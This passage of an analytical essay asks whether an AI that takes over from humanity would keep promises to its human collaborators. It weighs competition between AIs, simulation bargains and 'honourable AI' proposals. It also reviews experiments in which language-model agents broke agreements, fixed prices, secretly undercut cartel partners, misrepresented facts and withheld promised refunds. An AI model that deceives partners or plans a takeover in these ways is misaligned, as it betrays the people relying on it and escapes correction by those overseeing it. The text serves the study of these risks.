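Competition would help collaborators more if people could not tell in advance how much an AI would take. People deciding where to move would then have to judge each AI by how it had treated others, so they would have good reason to care if it had broken a promise to humans. An AI that needed many skilled workers might pay its old helpers to attract new ones. Both *r* and *v* in the reputation condition would then be high.

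### What ends the competition

This protection disappears when people can't leave, when the AIs collude or when one becomes far stronger than the rest. Colluding AIs could remove it just by agreeing to send back anyone who fled, even if they didn't agree on how much to take.

If Anyone Builds It suggests that the AIs could also fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition, or build a single successor that represents their combined goals. That successor would have an obligation to the human collaborators only if one of the original AIs had insisted on it when they negotiated those goals.

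It is also unclear whether there would be several comparable AIs. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a single winner plausible but calls the question hard to settle. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI wins, because no other agents would be left to learn from how the winner treated humans. He estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves without more chips. But that is only a personal estimate, and a single AI could also win more slowly by defeating or absorbing its rivals.

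AIs can stop competing for people even while they remain rivals. If machines do all the mining, an AI loses nothing when the miners leave, and other AIs have no reason to welcome them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the rule that taking someone's property is worthwhile if its value minus the cost of stealing it exceeds what the owner would produce with it. If the property is worth 10 and costs 2 to steal, the owner is safe while producing at least 8. An owner who produces nothing is safe only if stealing costs at least 10. Losing other AIs' trust counts towards that cost, but it would have to make up most of it.

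### Distant civilisations

An AI that had defeated every rival on Earth might still expect to meet others in space. Suppose it will meet an alien civilisation in 10,000 years, and the aliens will trade with it only if it kept its promises. With a yearly discount factor of 0.999, the trade would have to be worth about 110 units of value a year to justify giving up 5 units today to keep a promise. With a factor of 0.9999, less than 0.002 units a year would be enough. A very patient AI could therefore care about its reputation with aliens it might not meet for thousands of years.

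The aliens would also have to find out how the AI had treated its human collaborators, and by then it would have controlled the records for 10,000 years. Aliens able to inspect its mind could learn the truth, but they could also see whether it would cheat them, and they might not care whether it had cheated anyone else.

Some writers think an AI could make a deal with a civilisation it never meets. In acausal trade, each side does something the other wants because each can predict that the other will do its part. For example, people in possible worlds where humans aligned AI might give up some resources to benefit a misaligned AI in another world if it spared the humans there. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks the idea is easier to understand as a proposal about simulations.

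### Someone running a simulation

Matolcsi traces the simulation argument to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The argument also appears briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version, a future human civilisation with an aligned superintelligence runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated society, the simulators give it ten real planets if it leaves people free on Earth and changes its own code so that it can never harm them. It must do both before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real.

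If an AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation spares the Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. If it values each planet equally, this is worthwhile when the chance of being in such a simulation is at least one in eleven. If it later discovers that its world is real, its new code still prevents it from harming anyone.

Nate Soares had argued against several versions of this idea. He saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would be among those most interested in simulating this moment in history, and would probably care about the people in it. Soares also thought that successful worlds might be too rare. If humans were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, the survivors would not have enough resources to trade for even one star for everyone else.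 Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and adds that they could be calculated from 200 years ago, when more outcomes were still open.

Soares also objected that the survivors would not know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. This is less of a problem in a simulation, because the AI can use its ten planets for whatever it wants, with some restrictions to prevent torture. Soares also suspected that the survivors would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that only a few people would have to contribute, and promises to be one of them if he gets the chance.

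The remaining question is how the AI itself would estimate the odds. Matolcsi hopes that an AI will read his proposal and take it as evidence that such simulations exist. But an AI might equally expect simulators with different preferences, and nobody knows whether it would put the chance above one in eleven.

Even if the argument works, it gives the AI more reason to spare humanity than to keep its promises to collaborators. Matolcsi would give the AI its planets for leaving people alone and deduct some for every person it killed during the takeover, but he offers nothing for keeping promises to those who helped it. Simulators who cared about humanity might let the collaborators live in peace with everyone else, but they would have little reason to reward an AI for giving the collaborators a country to rule.

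## Whether an AI might value keeping its word

An AI that no longer needed to impress anyone would still reward its helpers if it valued keeping its word as an end in itself. V represents that value in the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V. If the AI has nothing to gain from its helpers and nothing to fear from anyone, it will reward them only if V alone is at least as large as C, what it gives up by doing so.

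An AI might treat keeping its word as one good thing among many. The value it places on doing so, V, is then limited, and it breaks a promise whenever keeping it would mean giving up something it values more. Or it might treat a promise as some people treat a marriage, and stop comparing it with the alternatives. The difference matters most if the AI's goal is insatiable, because an AI that still weighs its promises against such a goal finds them harder to keep as it grows more capable.

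### An AI that never lies

*Honorable AI*, an online note by Kaarel, argues in detail that people might be able to find or create an AI of the second sort. It proposes that humans create an AI about as intelligent as a person, keep it isolated, satisfy themselves that it is extremely honourable, and then offer it a deal. The AI would promise to destroy every attempt to build human-level AI for 1,000 years, while disturbing human life as little as possible. After that, it would leave with its kind for one half of the universe and leave the other half to humans. If it agreed, people would connect it to the outside world and let it become as powerful as it could. Like an AI's collaborators, they would give it power first and then depend on it to keep its word.

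Kaarel's argument relies on the AI having two traits. First, it never lies, and it never tries to forget or confuse itself so that it can say something false without lying. Second, it can commit itself, meaning it can turn itself into an agent that will do a certain thing later, and can tell whether it has succeeded. If it had to answer "no" when people asked whether it would carry out the deal, it would lose its half of the universe. It therefore makes itself into an agent that will keep the promise, truthfully answers "yes", and later carries out the deal. Parfit's traveller stays in the desert because he can't change himself in this way.

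An honourable AI might pay its human collaborators what it promised even if it had no affection for them. Kaarel expects that the great majority of honourable AIs would treat humans much worse if they had made no promises to them.

Kaarel also claims that honour is far more natural than most properties people would like an AI to have. Kaarel considers a creature of roughly human intelligence picked at random from planets where life has evolved, and in the discussion below the note puts the chance that it would be honourable enough at one in ten billion or more. This is tiny, but Kaarel thinks it is far higher than the chance that the creature would share human values or willingly let its makers correct it. One commenter estimates the chance of honour at between one in a thousand and one in ten million, because many intelligent species might be better than humans at reading one another.

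Odds like these might be good enough for people who can search through many candidates and reject the dishonest ones, but collaborators would have to take the AI that approached them. That AI also wouldn't be an evolved creature, and Kaarel concedes that the odds could be much lower for an AI that became capable by practising mathematics and engineering. Kaarel also expects that training AIs on tests of integrity would mostly produce ones that looked honourable and then broke the promise that mattered.

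### Doubts about the argument

Kaarel suspects that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would not keep such a promise to aliens. Keeping it might take more than a million years of the AI's own experience, with little outside punishment for giving up. Kaarel would want to read a candidate's essays on Parfit's desert case before trusting them, and worries that unnoticed features of the situation might lead even people who had thought it through to break the promise. In the comments, Kaarel can't name anyone who would make the promise and keep it with more than 90 percent probability. Kaarel would not make it yet either, though ten years of practice might help.

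The longest reply comes from a commenter called TsviBT, who thinks it more natural to be honest only with those who can tell the difference. In TsviBT's hypothetical example, a person who has promised something to aliens who eat babies should break the promise if tricking them would work, because stopping them matters more. TsviBT would generally keep commitments to humans, but out of concern for them rather than because a theory of rational choice demands it. TsviBT has once gone back on a major commitment after thinking it over.

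Kaarel replies that an AI could become dishonest in new dealings with strangers and still keep its old promises, which is all the plan needs. Some commitments, such as deciding to become a circus artist or take over the family business, also change what a person cares about. TsviBT agrees that people can commit themselves like this, but considers it mainly a human trait that applies to people one wants to be close to. TsviBT doubts that it would extend to a bargain with someone who isn't a friend.

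Neither position shows what an AI would do, but TsviBT's is more worrying for collaborators because their reward would depend on the AI's later opinion of them. The AI could decide that it should never have promised to let someone rule a country.

### Honour as a by-product of evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they trace human honour to repeated dealings, in which a reputation for keeping promises is useful. But the benefit comes late, and natural selection does not easily produce genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. It was easier to evolve a general distaste for lying and cheating, which leads people to keep some promises that do them no good, and occasionally to die rather than act dishonourably.

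AI training instead uses gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the same shortcut. An AI that can tell when its reputation is at stake has no practical need for a general distaste for cheating.

They add that human honour isn't very reliable either. Not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers, and many people in history have betrayed their backers soon after rising to power.

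Training an AI on examples of kept deals might not help. Evolution gave people tastes that once helped them survive and have children, and people later invented ice cream to satisfy those tastes, though it does little for either goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's attachment to deals to go wrong in a similar way. For instance, an AI might come to want as many kept promises in its records as possible, and fill a data centre with programs that promise one another trivial favours. It might also pay its human helpers, since that would add another kept promise to its records, or it might persuade them to sign a release from its promise.

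This account of where human honour came from is plausible, but language models might not need to rediscover the shortcut that produced it. They learn from text by people who already have a sense of honour, so they could copy it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for weaker AIs, but don't expect the copied character to stay in control of a superintelligence. Kaarel is more hopeful about honour in general, but also thinks present models are not close to imitating a human well enough for the plan. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would survive a very large increase in capability, which nobody has observed.

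### Faithful to a few

An AI that recruits helpers to overthrow everyone else has almost certainly deceived someone, so Kaarel's argument, which begins with an AI that never lies, doesn't apply to most such AIs. A strictly truthful AI could conspire by staying silent, but it would have to avoid answering any direct question about its plans.

An AI that deceives its enemies might still be honest with its friends, just as smugglers who lie to customs officers may still divide the profits as they agreed. But the AI decides who its friends are. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents took risks for one another while breaking into a human-run company. If an AI is loyal only to other AIs, its human helpers are outsiders to it, and it might deceive them too.

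Whether an AI would value keeping its word depends largely on how far its values differ from human ones. Suppose training gave it nearly all the values its developers wanted, including respect for promises, but it also concluded that it would govern better than people do. It might lie to its developers and still keep its promises to its human collaborators, as a spy might lie to a foreign government and still pay his agents. An AI that cared only about paperclips would be indifferent to people, so any respect for promises would have to come from something other than concern for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI much closer to this second kind. Nobody knows whether training can go wrong in only one respect and leave the AI's other values intact.

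But an AI with nearly human values is not obviously a better partner for someone who betrays humanity. It would share many ordinary moral judgements, possibly including the condemnation of traitors. Having taken power to govern well, it could easily conclude that giving a collaborator a province was a mistake, though it would have less reason to object to a pension. It might also look after everyone else so well that the collaborators had gained little by helping it.

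Kaarel considers two other traits that might protect people, and thinks both would be harder to obtain than honour. One is deep respect for the autonomy of beings that already exist, which an AI that overthrew humanity would seem to lack. The other is a capacity for real friendship, even with aliens. Friendship is the more promising of the two for the AI's human helpers, because an AI could be a friend to a few of them and an enemy to everyone else. Some evidence from humans suggests that personal contact matters. A commenter on Kaarel's note cites a 2010 experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, in which people were more likely to treat the other person well after making a promise in their own words, but not after making a bare promise, such as by ticking a box. An AI that had learned honour from people might have learned this distinction too.

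### Promises between vending businesses

Experiments can at least show how current models treat their promises. Many such promises have been collected from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Usually, four AI agents each manage a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and competes for the highest profit. The agents set prices, buy stock and email one another, and can send each other money or goods. Andon Labs instructs them to run the business profitably and neither encourages nor discourages deception.

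*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,583 emails that 13 models sent in 20 of these simulations. The agents kept about a third of the 525 promises to send money or goods that could be checked against the simulator's records. They kept 31.5 percent of the 467 promises in neutral emails and 56.9 percent of the 58 in emails that the study calls misaligned.

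An email counts as misaligned if it makes a threat, proposes to fix prices, manipulates the recipient or makes a false statement of fact. A language model sorted the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The label does not mean that the sender broke a promise or had bad goals in general. For example, an agent could send a misaligned email that proposed a cartel and promised ten bottles of water, and then deliver the water.

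Four models made at least five checkable promises in each kind of email, and all four kept more of those in misaligned emails.

| Model | Kept in neutral emails | Kept in misaligned emails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 39% |

Four out of four would happen by chance one time in sixteen, so the pattern is weak evidence at best. If it is real, the agents may have cared more about transfers that were part of a scheme. The study also counts offers as promises, and some neutral offers may have lapsed because the other business didn't want the goods.

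Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were not simply incapable of following through. Forgetting is still a possible explanation, since an agent could remember a deal it had schemed over and lose track of a casual favour. The researchers did not trace why individual promises failed, but they did look for deliberate deception in the agents' reasoning. They found an explicit intention behind 33 of the 218 misaligned emails for which reasoning was available, mostly in proposals to fix prices. Another 69 emails looked harmless, but the agent's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something.

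False statements of fact looked more like carelessness. The main audit found no explicit intention behind any of the 131 it examined. Agents made 137 false claims about past payments, all of which they could have checked. In 73 percent of these cases, they had read the account ledger within the previous simulated day. But the researchers saw only summaries of the agents' reasoning and say they can neither establish nor rule out intent.

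Two of their other results differ from what one might expect of selective honesty. More capable models did not send misaligned emails disproportionately to less capable ones. Such emails also became rarer over the year, although by the last-round argument, cheating should increase near the end. But neither result measures broken promises, and the strongest business in the simulation had far less power over the others than a dominant AI would have.

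### A refund that never came

In the clearest case of a deliberate breach, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a $3.50 refund to a simulated customer who had complained about an expired Snickers bar. According to the website Claude World, the model then reasoned that every dollar counted and decided not to send the money. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies. Much like a collaborator after the AI's victory, the customer had nothing more to offer and no way to punish the model, and the model withheld even this trivial sum. But its prompt had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it may have treated that instruction as overriding its promise.

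Later models behaved differently from one another. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported no instance of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels. Opus 5 then broke 11 agreements, far more than its competitors, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. It agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once they had agreed (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

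These agents cheated their accomplices, which is what an AI's collaborators have to fear. Members of a price cartel arguably ought to break their agreement, but undercutting the others by a cent suggests that these agents did so to win customers, not because they had decided the cartel was wrong.

A model that breaks one kind of obligation may respect another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 over six simulated years. In one of those years, Opus 5 reasoned that it would face no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests.

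### Announcements in games

Models are unlikely to forget their promises in shorter experiments. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six single-round games. In one game, diners split a bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive dish, so the others pay part of the price of an expensive order. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would really do.

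On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, with a range from 29.4 to 68.2 percent. They did so in 72.9 percent of cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38.4 percent of cases where they could gain at its expense. Most of their explanations showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. But the models had not chosen the announcements, and the prompt told them to maximise their payout, so they may have treated the announcement as one more detail in a puzzle.

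A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. The share of announcements they broke varied widely from game to game. In groups of its own copies, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9 percent of them in a game where someone has to volunteer at a personal cost. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2 and 98.6 percent, depending on the game.

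In the settings where agents broke their word most often, they had already described the breach in their private plans more than 90 percent of the time. This looks much more deliberate than the behaviour in the single-round games. The design may have encouraged it by requiring agents to state their intended action and planned announcement separately, which suggests that the two could differ.

Some of these breaches harmed nobody. In the diners' game, Llama agents typically announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and all of them ended up better off than a group of GPT-5.2 agents who ordered the expensive one. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds. Shi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned that deception didn't benefit it, though it may also have been reacting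 to the wording of the prompts. If it did learn this, its honesty was a strategy, because an agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake would not have needed to learn that honesty was to its advantage.

Models also sometimes misunderstand what they have promised. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while the other player cooperated. In another exchange, it described mutual defection as cooperation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that a model cannot keep because its setup does not give it the necessary abilities. For example, a model with no memory between conversations might promise, without lying, to remember someone's birthday.

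### How far the experiments reach

A more capable AI would make fewer of these mistakes, because it would know what it had promised, to whom, and whether it had paid. If poor record-keeping caused most of the broken promises between vending businesses, they are weak evidence about an AI able to run the world. The deliberate breaches are more relevant but harder to interpret. The goal of maximising a bank balance can never be fully satisfied, and models given this goal in a prompt sometimes broke promises that would have cost them very little to keep. A misaligned AI's own goals might affect its honesty in the same way, or it might keep its word more readily without an instruction to put profit first.

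The models may also have doubted that they were dealing with real people. Retail Systems reports that the models in the vending test knew they were in a simulation. A model that breaks promises in a simulation may still keep them to real people, just as someone who cheats in a board game may still repay a loan. But a model that kept all its promises in such a test could just be trying to look good to its examiners.

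A more informative experiment would give a model no instruction to maximise anything and have it make the same promise to two partners, one who could still help or punish it and one who no longer could. If it treated them equally, that would be some evidence that it valued keeping its word. None of the experiments above makes this comparison. Even a good result would apply only to the version tested. The same developer released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 within a year, and the improvement that Andon Labs saw in Opus 4.8 did not last into Opus 5.
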